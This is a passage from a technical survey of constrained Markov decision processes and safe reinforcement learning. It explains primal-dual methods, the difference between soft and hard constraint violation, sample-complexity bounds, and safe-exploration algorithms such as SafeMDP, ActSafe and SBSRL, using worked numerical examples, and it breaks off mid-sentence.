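For a fixed λ, λb is a constant, and the rest is the value of π in an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc. Any method for ordinary MDPs can maximise it, so the only new task is to find the right λ. This works because, in a CMDP, the optimal value is the same whether π or λ is chosen first. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) credits this result to earlier work by Paternain and colleagues. Intuitively, a learner that tosses a coin between two policies before each episode gets a weighted average of their rewards and costs, so the achievable combinations of reward and cost form a convex set.

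A primal-dual algorithm searches for the policy (the primal variable) and the multiplier (the dual variable) together. In round t it computes

$$\pi_t = \arg\max_\pi V^\pi_{r-\lambda_t c}(\rho), \qquad \lambda_{t+1} = \Big[\lambda_t + \eta\big(V_c^{\pi_t}(\rho) - b\big)\Big]_{[0,U]}.$$

λ rises after a policy that exceeds the budget and falls after one that stays below it, and the step size η controls how fast. The brackets keep λ between 0 and a ceiling U, which has to lie above the optimal λ. The Slater constant ζ, the gap between the budget and the lowest achievable cost, gives such a ceiling, because the optimal λ is at most the extra reward that the best policy earns over the lowest-cost policy, divided by ζ. Many practical versions improve the policy a little in each round instead of solving the whole MDP.

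### An example with two actions

In a one-step example, a risky action has reward 1 and cost 1, a safe action has reward 0.4 and cost 0, and the budget for expected cost is 0.25. If the learner takes the risky action with probability p, its expected reward is 0.4 + 0.6p and its expected cost is p. The best choice within the budget is p = 0.25, which gives an expected reward of 0.55.

With a multiplier of λ, the risky action is worth 1 − λ and the safe action is worth 0.4. The two values are equal at λ = 0.6, which is the right multiplier. The upper bound from the Slater constant is exact here, because the best policy earns 0.15 more than the safe action, and 0.15/0.25 = 0.6.

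But even at the right price, the learner has no reason to take the risk a quarter of the time, because both actions are worth the same. At any lower price it always takes the risk, and at any higher price it never does. With η = 0.1 and a multiplier of 0.59, it goes through the following cycle:

| Episode | λ | Worth of the risky action | Choice | Cost minus budget | Reward minus 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
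| 1 | 0.590 | 0.410 | risky | +0.75 | +0.45 |
| 2 | 0.665 | 0.335 | safe | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| 3 | 0.640 | 0.360 | safe | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| 4 | 0.615 | 0.385 | safe | −0.25 | −0.15 |

After the fourth episode the multiplier is back at 0.59 and the cycle repeats. The last two columns each add up to zero, so the learner's average cost equals the budget and its average reward equals the best reward. Yet in every fourth episode it plays a policy whose expected cost is four times the budget.

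The averages come out right in general because each round adds η times that round's excess to the multiplier λ, and λ cannot grow beyond a fixed limit. In the example, λ starts at zero and never exceeds 0.675, so the total excess can never be more than 0.675/0.1 = 6.75. Over 1,000 episodes, that is less than 0.007 per episode. The same update also explains the bad start, because the learner takes the risk eight times in a row before λ rises from 0 to 0.6.

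### When errors cancel

There are two ways to add up violations over K episodes:

$$\text{soft} = \Big[\sum_{k=1}^K \big(V_c^{\pi_k}-b\big)\Big]_+ , \qquad \text{hard} = \sum_{k=1}^K \big[V_c^{\pi_k}-b\big]_+ ,$$

where [x]₊ is x if x is positive and zero otherwise. Soft violation lets a cautious episode cancel a dangerous one, while hard violation does not. Over 1,000 episodes of the cycle above, the soft violation is 0 and the hard violation is 187.5.

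This distinction matters when the policy changes gradually, as it does in most practical algorithms, because each swing can last for many episodes, so that a long run of reckless episodes follows a long run of overly cautious ones. Müller and colleagues point out that driving too carefully in the next episode does not make up for crashing a vehicle into a wall. The distinction may seem minor in a one-step task, since the best policy there also takes the risk a quarter of the time.

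*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) traces the cancellation to these oscillations, which keep individual policies from even approximately meeting the budget. Algorithms that solve each constrained problem directly by linear programming avoid this problem, and their hard violation grows only with √K. But the linear program needs variables for every state and action, so practitioners with large problems usually prefer primal-dual methods.

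Müller and colleagues therefore damp the oscillations by adding a regularisation term to the Lagrangian:

$$L_\tau(\pi,\lambda) = L(\pi,\lambda) + \tau\Big(\text{entropy}(\pi) + \tfrac12\lambda^2\Big).$$

The entropy term rewards the learner for not committing fully to one action, because entropy is highest when the policy is most random. The λ² term pulls the multiplier towards zero in every round. With both terms and small enough steps, the policy and the multiplier settle close to a single solution.

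This solution differs slightly from the one the designer wanted. In the two-action example, it takes the risk about 32% of the time with τ = 0.1, which exceeds the budget, and about 25.6% of the time with τ = 0.01. So τ has to be small, but a smaller τ damps the swings more slowly.

This trade-off leads to a slow rate. Müller and colleagues prove that their algorithm's hard violation over K episodes of a tabular problem grows at most like K^(13/14), or about K^0.93. The same bound holds for the reward lost in episodes that earn less than the best safe policy. The average violation per episode therefore goes to zero, and so does the share of episodes that exceed the budget by more than any given amount. But the bound on the average shrinks only like K^(-1/14), so halving it takes 2¹⁴, or about 16,000, times as many episodes.

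They also tested the method on small random CMDPs with five states, five actions and five steps. They had to make reward and safety conflict on purpose, because in a fully random problem the two are almost unrelated and the constraint is easy to meet. The standard primal-dual algorithm kept violating the constraint for as long as they ran it. Changing its learning rate made the swings faster or slower but no smaller. The regularised version settled down, but they picked its settings by hand because the theorem's settings would have needed far more episodes to show a benefit. When they allowed errors to cancel, the standard algorithm scored better.

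In 2024, Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff published an algorithm for linear CMDPs with a bound of order √K on hard violation, but Müller and colleagues note that the algorithm takes exponential time to run.

### What a constraint costs in a finite problem

Most of the sample-complexity results concern the policy that the learner returns at the end. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, settle the question for tabular problems in which the learner has no simulator and has to play whole episodes. In each episode, their algorithm does the following:

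1. It estimates the transition probabilities from past visits. It refreshes these estimates only when the number of visits to some state-action pair at some step has doubled.
2. It adds an uncertainty bonus to the reward and subtracts one from the cost, so an untried action looks both lucrative and harmless.
3. It runs many rounds of primal-dual updates inside this estimated model.
4. It plays one of the resulting policies, picked at random, and records what happens.

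At the end, it returns a random mixture of all the policies it has played.

The multiplier is useful in the proof as well as in the algorithm. The best tabular proofs work backwards from the last step, so that the estimated value of the next state does not depend on the data for the current step. A budget for the whole episode would break this independence, because it ties the choices at every step to the costs at all the others. Fixing the multiplier removes the budget from the planning problem and restores the independence. Liu, Li and Yang also round the multiplier to one of finitely many values, so that the proof can cover each value in turn.

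Under relaxed feasibility, where the returned policy may exceed the budget by ε, the algorithm needs about SAH³/ε² episodes, up to constants and logarithms. This is the same order as for a problem with no constraint at all, and the lower bound for unconstrained problems shows that no algorithm can improve on it. The factors arise as follows:

- SA is the number of state-action pairs the learner has to try.
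- H² comes from the variance of the total reward, which can be as large as H².
- The third factor of H arises because each step has its own transition probabilities, and the errors in H separate estimates add up.
- 1/ε² is the usual statistical price of precision, since halving the error takes four times as much data.

The bound on samples does not depend on the Slater constant ζ. When ζ is tiny, the right Lagrange multiplier can be very large, but the algorithm plans with a budget loosened by ε/2, which guarantees some slack and keeps the multiplier below about 2H/ε. However, the algorithm needs a lot of computing time: with H = 10 and ε = 0.1, the theorem requires on the order of 10⁸ planning rounds in each episode.

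### The price of allowing no excess

Strict feasibility is more expensive. If the returned policy may not exceed the budget at all, Liu, Li and Yang need about SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes. The ratio between the two settings is

$$\frac{SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)}{SAH^3/\varepsilon^2} = \frac{H^2}{\zeta^2} = \frac{10^2}{0.5^2} = 400$$

for a horizon of 10 and a Slater constant of 0.5. The problem with a million states and 10 actions took 10¹² episodes, or 32 years at a thousand episodes per second. Under strict feasibility it takes 4 × 10¹⁴ episodes, or about 12,700 years.

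The factor comes from a safety margin. Since the learner's cost estimates are never exact, it plans with a tighter budget, b − Δ. This reduces the reward it can earn, and mixing two policies gives a bound on the loss. Suppose the learner follows the lowest-cost policy with probability Δ/ζ and otherwise follows the best policy within the original budget b. The expected cost is then at most b − Δ, because the lowest-cost policy is ζ below b. The expected reward falls by at most HΔ/ζ, because no episode can lose more than H.

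To keep this loss below ε/2, Liu, Li and Yang set the margin Δ to ζε/(2H), which is 0.0025 in the example. The margin is useful only if it is larger than the errors in the cost estimates, so the learner has to estimate costs to within about ζε/H instead of ε. Since the number of episodes needed grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, the learner needs (H/ζ)² times as many.

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, had already proved that even with a generative model, any algorithm that guarantees strict feasibility needs on the order of SA/((1−γ)⁵ε²ζ²) samples in the worst case. Liu, Li and Yang translate this into SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) for episodes of length H, which matches their upper bound. The lower bound also applies to learning without a generative model, because an algorithm that has one could use it to simulate ordinary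 episodes.

The proof uses a family of SA + 1 CMDPs that are identical except for one transition probability. In each of them, a small error in estimating the cost makes the best policy appear to violate the constraint. A simpler example shows how such an error can lose much of the reward. Suppose the budget is 0.25, the best policy has reward 1 and costs exactly 0.25, and the lowest-cost policy has reward 0 and costs 0.24. A learner that can only establish that the best policy costs at most 0.26 has to follow the lowest-cost policy half the time, and loses half the reward. If the lowest-cost policy cost 0 instead, the same uncertainty would lose only about 4% of the reward.

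So whether the constraint requires only modestly more samples depends on the slack ζ. With H = 10, the factor is 4 for ζ = 5, but 40,000 for ζ = 0.05. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) finds the same 1/ζ² factor for tasks that never end, where the learner maximises its average reward per step.

The designer rarely knows ζ in advance, but Vaswani and colleagues show how to estimate it to within a factor of 2, using about SA/((1−γ)³ζ²) extra samples. According to *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025), any positive lower bound on ζ also works, though the number of samples then depends on that bound. Under relaxed feasibility, Vaswani and colleagues' sample size grows only by a factor of log(m+1) with m constraints.

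Strict feasibility is still the weakest of the five meanings of "safe", because it limits only the expected cost of the returned mixture. In the two-action example, choosing at random among the four policies in the cycle meets the budget exactly, but one of those policies always takes the risk. Liu, Li and Yang motivate their work with collisions and injuries during training, but their theorems bound the soft violation, so cautious episodes can offset dangerous ones. A guarantee for every episode requires further knowledge, such as a policy known from the start to be safe.

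### Large problems with known features

The factor S still appears in all of these results. Liu, Li and Yang leave function approximation to future research, but other work has already extended constraints to linear models.

In a linear CMDP, the cost, reward and transitions are all linear functions of known features. A learner can therefore run one regression for reward and one for cost on the same data, and combine the results using the current multiplier. Ding and colleagues (2021) bounded regret and soft violation by terms that grow with √K and do not depend on the number of states. Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff (2022) gave bounds of the same kind for a method that does not estimate the transition probabilities.

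*Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) lists the 2022 bound in a table as √(d³H⁴K)/ζ, which is the LSVI-UCB bound divided by ζ. With ζ = 0.5, the regret bound doubles, and the 10⁹ episodes of the earlier example become 4 × 10⁹, which take about 46 days instead of 12. The 2022 bound is the best evidence for the view that constraints add little to the difficulty of learning, as long as violations may cancel.

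(Another comparison table, in Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, gives √(d³H³K) for the same result. The difference is probably one of notation, as with the two forms of the LSVI-UCB bound. The same table lists a variant with zero soft violation, whose regret is larger by a factor of H.)

With a generative model, one can add a constraint to almost any existing solver for ordinary MDPs. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2025) proves this for a primal-dual method. If the solver's error, together with the error in evaluating a policy's cost, is at most f, the method returns a policy that loses at most 4f in reward and exceeds the budget by at most 6f. If the method is run with a tightened budget, the policy stays within the original budget and loses at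 most 16f/(ζ(1−γ)) in reward.

For γ = 0.9, ζ = 0.5 and a target error of 0.1, the solver must be accurate to about 0.017 under relaxed feasibility and about 0.0003 under strict feasibility. For linear CMDPs, the method samples only about d state-action pairs, whose features together cover every direction. It needs d²/((1−γ)⁴ε²) samples under relaxed feasibility and d²/((1−γ)⁶ε²ζ²) under strict feasibility. With d = 10, these come to 10⁸ and 4 × 10¹⁰, a ratio of 400, as in the tabular case with H = 10. Liu, Yang and Vaswani conjecture that only the dependence on 1/(1−γ) can be improved.

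The number of samples needed rises steeply under weaker assumptions. *Confident Natural Policy Gradient for Local Planning in qπ-realizable Constrained MDPs* (Tian, Yang and Szepesvári, 2024) assumes only that every policy's reward and cost values are linear in known features, and the transitions need not be linear. Like SimGolf, its algorithm uses a simulator with resets. It reuses each batch of data for several policy updates, as long as the policy stays close enough to the one that collected the data. This reduces the sample complexity's dependence on the error ε from 1/ε⁴ to 1/ε³.

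The full bounds are much larger than those for linear CMDPs. With d = 10, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and ζ = 0.5, the bound is about 8 × 10¹⁶ queries for relaxed feasibility and about 6 × 10²⁰ for strict feasibility. The best bound that Tian and colleagues cite for the same setting without a constraint is d/((1−γ)⁴ε²), or 10⁷ queries. These are upper bounds, so a constraint may add far fewer queries than the difference between them, but nobody has yet proved this.

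Tian and colleagues also allow for slightly inaccurate features. If every value is within ω of a linear function, relaxed feasibility has an extra error of order √d·ω/((1−γ)²ζ), which is about 630ω in the example. Strict feasibility holds only if ω is below roughly ε(1−γ)³ζ²/(1+√d), or 0.000006, although values can be as high as 10. Hand-made features are unlikely to be that accurate.

### When the learner has to find the features

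In a low-rank CMDP, as in a low-rank MDP, the learner has to find the features while it explores. Two papers from 2026 bound regret and constraint violation during this process, and each claims to be the first to do so.

Zhou and colleagues fit a model of the transitions by maximum likelihood and then plan with the learned features, an uncertainty bonus and a multiplier. To learn good features, the algorithm has to try actions that its current plan would avoid, so the policies it executes include random exploration and differ from the ones it computes. Regret and soft violation grow with √K for the computed policies and with K^(3/4) for the executed ones.

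A second version of Zhou and colleagues' algorithm controls hard violation. It plans with the highest cost that is still plausible given the data, whereas the first version is optimistic. They state that neither version guarantees safety in each episode.

MFRLC, an algorithm by Liu, Xiong and colleagues, learns features without modelling the transitions. It looks for features that can predict the next state's value for every value function in a large class. To do this, it repeatedly searches for the function whose next-state values the current features predict worst. It then runs a constrained form of LSVI-UCB on those features. Its regret and soft violation both grow with K^(3/4).

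The table below collects the results for large state spaces, leaving out constants and logarithms. A is the number of actions.

| Source | Assumptions and data | Reward guarantee | Constraint guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues (2021) | Linear, known features, online | Regret √(d²H⁶K) | Soft violation √(d²H⁶K) |
| Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff (2022) | Linear, known features, online | Regret √(d³H⁴K)/ζ | Soft violation √(d³H⁴K)/ζ |
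| Liu, Yang and Vaswani | Linear, known features, generative model | Error ε after d²/((1−γ)⁴ε²) samples | Excess of at most ε |
| As above, strict | As above | Error ε after d²/((1−γ)⁶ε²ζ²) samples | No excess |
| Tian and colleagues | All policies' values linear in known features, simulator with resets | Error ε after d²/((1−γ)¹¹ε³ζ³) queries | Excess of at most ε |
| As above, strict | As above, with nearly exact features | Error ε after d²/((1−γ)¹⁴ε³ζ⁶) queries | No excess |
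| Zhou and colleagues, computed policies | Low-rank, unknown features, sampled states | Regret Ad²√K/(1−γ)² | Soft violation Ad²√K/(1−γ)² |
| As above, executed policies | As above | Regret Ad²K^(3/4)/(1−γ)² | Soft violation Ad²K^(3/4)/(1−γ)² |
| Zhou and colleagues, hard version, computed policies | As above | Regret Ad²K^(3/4)/(1−γ)² | Hard violation Ad²√K/(1−γ)² |
| As above, executed policies | As above | Regret Ad²K^(7/8)/(1−γ)² | Hard violation Ad²K^(7/8)/(1−γ)² |
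| Liu, Xiong and colleagues | Low-rank, unknown features, online | Regret d²H³A^(3/2)K^(3/4)/ζ | Soft violation d²H³A^(3/2)K^(3/4)/ζ |

With d = A = 10 and γ = 0.9, Zhou and colleagues' bound on the average soft violation falls to 0.1 after 10¹² rounds for the computed policies and 10²⁴ for the executed ones. They scale total reward and cost to lie between 0 and 1, so 0.1 is a tenth of the maximum. For MFRLC with H = 10 and ζ = 0.5, the same calculation gives about 10³¹ rounds. These figures show that violations eventually become rare, but they give no useful information about a system that anyone could train.

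Both analyses also exclude some exploration from their bounds. In each round, MFRLC plays its current policy once and collects two more samples for every step of the episode, each time following the previous policy up to that step and then taking a completely random action. With a horizon of 10, the violation bound therefore covers one trajectory in 21, and the other 20 all end in a random action. Zhou and colleagues' bounds for the executed policies also do not fully cover each exploratory trajectory.

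### Why bad features damage reward and constraint together

The reward and cost estimates use the same learned features, so a mistake in the features affects both. Suppose a robot spends half its time in a corridor and half on a staircase, and its features don't distinguish the two. Driving fast has reward 1 in both places, but its cost is 1 on the staircase and 0 in the corridor. Driving slowly has reward 0.4 and cost 0. The budget is again 0.25.

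With correct features, the robot would drive fast all the time in the corridor and half the time on the staircase, for a reward of 0.85. With the merged features, driving fast appears to cost 0.5 everywhere, so the robot drives fast half the time in both places and gets a reward of only 0.7. It still meets the budget, but only while it divides its time evenly between the two. If it later spends 80% of its time on the staircase, its expected cost rises to 0.4.

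The merged features also produce the wrong multiplier, 1.2 instead of 0.6. In a primal-dual algorithm, a wrong multiplier changes the policy, which changes the data the learner uses to fit its next set of features. Liu, Xiong and colleagues describe the errors in the two objectives as tightly coupled, in a way that standard primal-dual proofs cannot handle.

A large multiplier λ also magnifies errors. The learner maximises the reward estimate minus λ times the cost estimate, so if both estimates are off by the same amount, the combined error can be 1 + λ times that amount. MFRLC allows λ to rise to 2H/ζ, which is 40 in the example.

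A constraint also makes the learner sensitive to errors that would otherwise be harmless. An unconstrained learner only has to rank policies correctly, so overestimating every policy's reward by the same amount doesn't change which one it chooses. But underestimating every policy's cost by the same amount can make a policy that violates the constraint look acceptable.

The proofs control these errors by assuming that the class of candidates contains the correct features exactly. In their experiments, Liu, Xiong and colleagues replace the search for the worst-predicted function with a neural network that learns to predict the next state, and note that their theorem does not cover this version. They also leave open whether any algorithm with unknown features can match the √K rate possible when the features are known.

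## The case for staying safe in every episode of learning

Most of the bounds in the last section let a learner exceed its budget early and make up for it later. But later caution doesn't help a robot that broke its arm in the third episode, or a patient whose first doses were too high. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) gives this as the main reason reinforcement learning rarely runs on physical systems outside universities.

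Researchers who take this view want every policy to be safe from the first episode on, and they accept that this requires prior knowledge. Their methods share three steps:

1. Begin with a policy, or a set of states, that is already known to be safe.
2. Keep track of all the models that fit the data so far, and act only in ways that are safe under the worst of them.
3. Collect data that rule out some of these models, so that more actions pass the test.

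The second step, called pessimism, is to assume that an untried action is as dangerous as the data allow. This is the opposite of the optimism about cost in Liu, Li and Yang's algorithm.

### Certifying one place from another

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) considers a rover on unknown terrain. Each place s has a safety score, and the rover must stay in places where the score is above a threshold h. The rover can predict exactly where each move will take it, but it can only learn the scores from noisy measurements.

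Their algorithm, SafeMDP, models the scores with a Gaussian process. This is a statistical model that gives a prediction and a margin of uncertainty for every place, with smaller margins near past measurements. SafeMDP also assumes that the score changes by at most L per unit of distance. If l(s′) is the lowest plausible score at a place s′ that is already safe, then another place s is certainly safe when

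$$l(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge h.$$

Suppose the threshold is 0, L is 0.1 per metre, and the score where the rover stands is 1 ± 0.4. The lowest plausible score is 0.6, so everything within 6 metres is safe. If further measurements narrow the margin to ± 0.1, the radius grows to 9 metres. These radii are safe only if L is not too low. If the score can really change by 0.3 per metre, then with the original margin the ground could become unsafe after 2 metres, but the rule would still give a safe radius of 6.

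A place can score as safe and still trap the agent, as a crater does if its floor is flat but its walls are too steep to climb. SafeMDP therefore enters a place only if it has a safe way in and a safe way back. Among the places it may visit, it chooses the most uncertain one where a favorable measurement would certify new ground as safe, and takes the shortest safe path there.

With high probability, SafeMDP explores everything it can safely reach and certify to within a chosen accuracy, and never enters an unsafe state. This is the third meaning of "safe", a limit that holds in every state. But the proof requires a finite map and moves with known, certain outcomes.

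### From safe states to safe policies

Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped the assumption that the learner knows how the system moves. They started with a rough physical model and learned its errors from data. Their statistical model must be calibrated, meaning that with high probability the true dynamics lie within its margins of uncertainty everywhere and at all times.

Safety can be defined as the ability to recover. A Lyapunov function v(x) gives each state x a height, with the target state at the bottom. If the policy moves the system downhill from every state below a certain height, the system can never leave that region and eventually reaches the target. Because the dynamics are uncertain, the test for downhill movement uses the highest plausible value of v after the next step.

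If v(x) = x² and the target is at 0, the height at x = 2 is 4. If the model predicts a next height of 3 ± 0.5, the state passes because even the upper bound, 3.5, is below 4. At x = 3 the height is 9, and a prediction of 8.5 ± 1 fails because the next height could be 9.5, although the system would probably still move downhill. More data near the edge of the region can narrow the margin until x = 3 passes too.

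In simulation, the algorithm trained a neural network to balance an inverted pendulum without the pendulum ever falling. But the method has to check the condition on a grid of states. With 100 points per dimension, a pendulum's angle and velocity require 10⁴ checks, while a system with 10 dimensions would require 10²⁰.

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, avoid the grid by certifying whole policies instead of states. Write V_c^π(f) for the expected total cost of policy π if the dynamics are f, and 𝓜 for the set of plausible dynamics. A policy is safe if

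$$\max_{f\in\mathcal{M}} V_c^\pi(f)\le b.$$

The idealised version of the ActSafe algorithm also allows new policies that are close enough to a safe one. Its guarantee is weaker than the earlier two because it limits the expected cost of an episode, which is the second meaning of "safe", rather than what happens in each state.

ActSafe first explores and then pursues reward. While exploring, it ignores the reward and plays the safe policy whose outcome is most uncertain, because a learner that only pursues reward may never gather the data needed to certify that a better policy is safe. Suppose a bridge offers a much shorter route, but the learner can only find out whether it will hold by testing it from the near end, which earns no reward. A learner that only pursues reward would never run the test, so it would keep taking the longer route.

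As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode is safe and the final policy is close to the best one the learner could reach by expanding its safe set. They believe this is the first result to combine safety during learning with a bound on the number of episodes when states and actions are continuous and the learner builds a model.

ActSafe was tested with Gaussian processes on a pendulum and on a cart-pole, a cart that has to swing up a pole and balance it. It incurred no safety cost while exploring, whereas a version that planned with only the mean prediction was unsafe. However, ActSafe's final reward was lower.

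For tasks with camera images, ActSafe replaced the Gaussian process with several neural networks and measured uncertainty by how much they disagreed. It had far fewer violations than other methods, but this count excluded a warm-up of 200,000 steps. The warm-up made up less than 5% of the data, though a real robot would need supervision throughout it.

### Replacing the worst case with samples

Finding the worst plausible dynamics is generally intractable, so practical versions of ActSafe and similar methods approximate it and lose the safety guarantee. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to keep the guarantee. Its algorithm, SBSRL, draws M complete models of the dynamics at random from a Gaussian process and requires each policy to be safe in all of them.

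Before each episode, SBSRL does the following:

1. It updates the Gaussian process with all the data so far, which gives a mean prediction μ and a margin of uncertainty for every state and action.
2. It clips the sampled models to these margins. If a sample predicts a speed of 1.4 and the data allow only 0.9 to 1.2, the prediction becomes 1.2.
3. It looks for the policy with the highest reward under μ whose cost is within a tightened budget in every sample, and whose outcome is uncertain enough to be worth observing.

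In symbols, the third step is

$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi(\mu)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c^\pi(f^m)\le b-\Delta_\zeta\ \text{ for } m=1,\dots,M,\qquad U^\pi(\mu)\ge u.$$

Here f¹ to f^M are the clipped samples, Δ_ζ is a safety margin, and U^π(μ) is the total uncertainty the learner expects to meet along the way.

The safety proof needs only one of the samples to be close to the true dynamics f*. The learner doesn't know which one it is, so it enforces the constraint on all of them. Suppose that sample m predicts every coordinate of the next state to within ζ. Then the expected cost of any policy differs between the sample and reality by at most

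$$\Delta_\zeta = \frac{\zeta\sqrt{d_x}\,H^2C_{\max}}{\sigma_w},$$

where d_x is the number of state coordinates, H the number of steps, C_max the highest cost per step and σ_w the size of the random noise in the dynamics. One factor of H arises because the models can diverge at any step, and the other because a divergence can affect the cost of all the remaining steps. The noise appears in the denominator because it blurs the difference between two nearby predictions.

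It follows that

$$V_c^\pi(f^*)\le V_c^\pi(f^m)+\Delta_\zeta\le (b-\Delta_\zeta)+\Delta_\zeta=b.$$

Clipping cannot spoil this argument. As long as the true dynamics lie within the margins, it can only move a sample closer to them.

Under the theorem, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy played during learning and the final policy keep their expected cost within the budget. For δ = 0.05, the chance that this holds throughout learning is at least 90%. Even then, the guarantee covers only a policy's average cost over runs, so a single run may exceed the budget.

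Vignola and colleagues also need a stronger starting point than ActSafe, which requires only policies that are actually safe. SBSRL requires a policy that stays below the budget by a fixed amount under every model that is plausible before learning begins. This slack resembles the Slater constant, except that it must hold under all these models at once. The margin Δ_ζ must be smaller than the slack so that the initial policy always remains available.

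### How many samples are enough

Vignola and colleagues take the required number of samples from earlier work by Prajapat and colleagues:

$$M\ \ge\ \frac{\log\delta}{\log\big(1-e^{-d_x(B^2/2+\varphi(\zeta))}\big)}.$$

The designer has to know the constant B, which limits how far the true dynamics can be from the initial model. The term φ(ζ) measures how unlikely it is that a random function from the Gaussian process stays within ζ of its mean everywhere. M grows exponentially with the number of coordinates because they all have to be close at the same time.

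With δ = 0.05, B = 1 and φ(ζ) = 2, a system with two coordinates needs 444 samples, one with four needs about 66,000, and one with seven needs about 120 million. With two coordinates, 30 samples guarantee only an 18% chance of including a close one.

These values are probably optimistic. With two coordinates, 10 steps, a maximum cost of 1 per step and noise of 0.1, the margin Δ_ζ is about 1,400ζ. Keeping the margin below 1, which is a tenth of the highest possible total cost, requires ζ below about 0.0007. Few random functions would stay that close to their mean everywhere, so φ(ζ) would usually be much larger than 2. Vignola and colleagues describe the bound as a conservative worst case and report that far fewer samples were enough in practice.

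### Exploration as a constraint

Many algorithms encourage exploration by adding a bonus for uncertainty to the reward, which means that someone has to choose its weight. Suppose a robot has three safe routes:

| Route | Expected reward | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.2 |
| B | 9 | 0.6 |
| C | 4 | 0.9 |

The robot takes route A if the bonus weight is below 2.5, B if it is between 2.5 and about 17, and C if it is higher. SBSRL instead sets a minimum for uncertainty. If the minimum is 0.5, the robot takes B, the most rewarding route that is uncertain enough to meet that minimum. If A were uncertain enough, the robot would take A. Once no safe policy reaches the minimum, SBSRL stops exploring and returns the policy with the highest predicted reward.

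The number of episodes before it stops depends on the information gain γ_N, the most that N observations could reduce the model's uncertainty. (This is not the discount factor, which has the same symbol.) Write γ for the information gain over all n episodes, and β for the factor that scales the model's margins so that they cover the truth. Leaving out constants, the argument is as follows:

- To reach a final error of ε, the minimum uncertainty per episode has to be about ε/β, so n episodes of exploration contain at least nε/β in total.
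- The uncertainty that the learner meets in reality over n episodes adds up to at most about √(nγ), because places it has visited become more certain.
- Converting from the model's predictions to reality costs another factor of β.

Together these give nε/β ≤ β√(nγ), or n ≤ β⁴γ/ε². Since β² grows in proportion to γ, exploration ends after about

$$n \approx \frac{\gamma^3}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{episodes}.$$

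If the information gain γ doubles, the bound on the number of episodes therefore grows about eightfold. For common smooth models, γ grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of observations. But the omitted constant, like the bound for ActSafe, contains a factor of H⁶, where H is the number of steps per episode. With 100 steps, that is 10¹². The safety theorem doesn't depend on this bound, so a learner that stops early is still safe but may have a poor policy.

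SBSRL's final policy is close to the best policy it can reach from its safe start through small changes that keep every policy along the way safe by some margin. Suppose a car can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, and every policy in between hits it. If the initial policy passes on the left, SBSRL may never find a faster route on the right.

### What Vignola and colleagues ran

The first tests of SBSRL used Gaussian processes and five random seeds on the pendulum and the cart-pole. SBSRL satisfied the constraint in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. A baseline that enforced the constraint only on the mean prediction violated it in both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL also found a good policy sooner than two versions of ActSafe, which spent their first three or five episodes on pure exploration.

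The second test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a target behind some tyres. A controller steered it 60 times per second. Because the motors and the motion-capture system respond with a delay, the learner also received recent measurements and commands, which made its observations 45-dimensional. The safety constraint limited the kinetic energy lost in collisions to 15, which allowed light contact with the tyres.

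A safe but slow policy first collected 25,000 transitions on the real car, or about seven minutes of driving if each transition is one control step. SBSRL then learned for 75 episodes with each of three seeds. It earned more reward than the initial policy and stayed within the budget throughout, while the baseline that used only the mean estimate had higher costs during training.

The comparison with the mean supports the central idea, since both learners started from the same data and differed in how they treated uncertainty. It is weaker evidence about rare accidents. Even if all 225 episodes had been independent and had stayed within the budget, they would rule out only violation rates above about 1.3%, with 95% confidence.

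In their appendix, Vignola and colleagues added five simulated tasks from two standard collections, SafetyGym and RWRL, some with a humanoid or a four-legged robot. They trained five initial models from the same recorded data and continued training each with five seeds, for 25 runs per task. SBSRL stayed safe in every episode and earned more reward than the safe baselines. MBPO, a similar method without pessimism, violated the constraint in some tasks. The policy that collected the initial data could be unsafe, so these results cover only the episodes after that data was collected.

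None of these experiments meets all the conditions of the theorem:

| | Safety theorem | Pendulum and cart-pole | Race car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of the dynamics | Gaussian process with known error bound | Gaussian process | Neural networks |
| Number of models | Enough to include a close one | 30 | 5 |
| Sampling | Complete models, kept throughout learning | New random draw at every step | One prediction per network |
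| Constraint on cost | Exact | Fixed penalty for violations | Adaptive penalty on learned cost estimates |
| Safe start | Policy safe under every initially plausible model | Recorded data for the cart-pole only | 25,000 recorded transitions |

In a separate comparison, Vignola and colleagues ran the pendulum and the cart-pole with complete models, as the theorem requires, though still with only 30 of them, and observed no violations. They state that with neural networks the method is a heuristic that the theorems don't cover. Adding networks kept the simulated cart-pole further from its limit but slightly reduced its reward. The method works in 45 dimensions, but its guarantee applies only to a version that nobody has run at that size.

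### Cheaper estimates and model-free methods

Gaussian processes are hard to scale because the time for an update grows with the cube of the number of observations, so ten times as much data takes a thousand times as long. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) return to the rover on a finite map and replace the Gaussian process with the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, a weighted average of nearby measurements.

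The CoLSafe-MDP algorithm stores running totals for every cell of the map. A new measurement changes only the totals of cells within a fixed distance λ, so the time per update doesn't grow with the amount of data. The rules for certifying new cells and for keeping a way back are much the same as in SafeMDP.

If all nearby measurements have equal weight, N of them give a margin of error of

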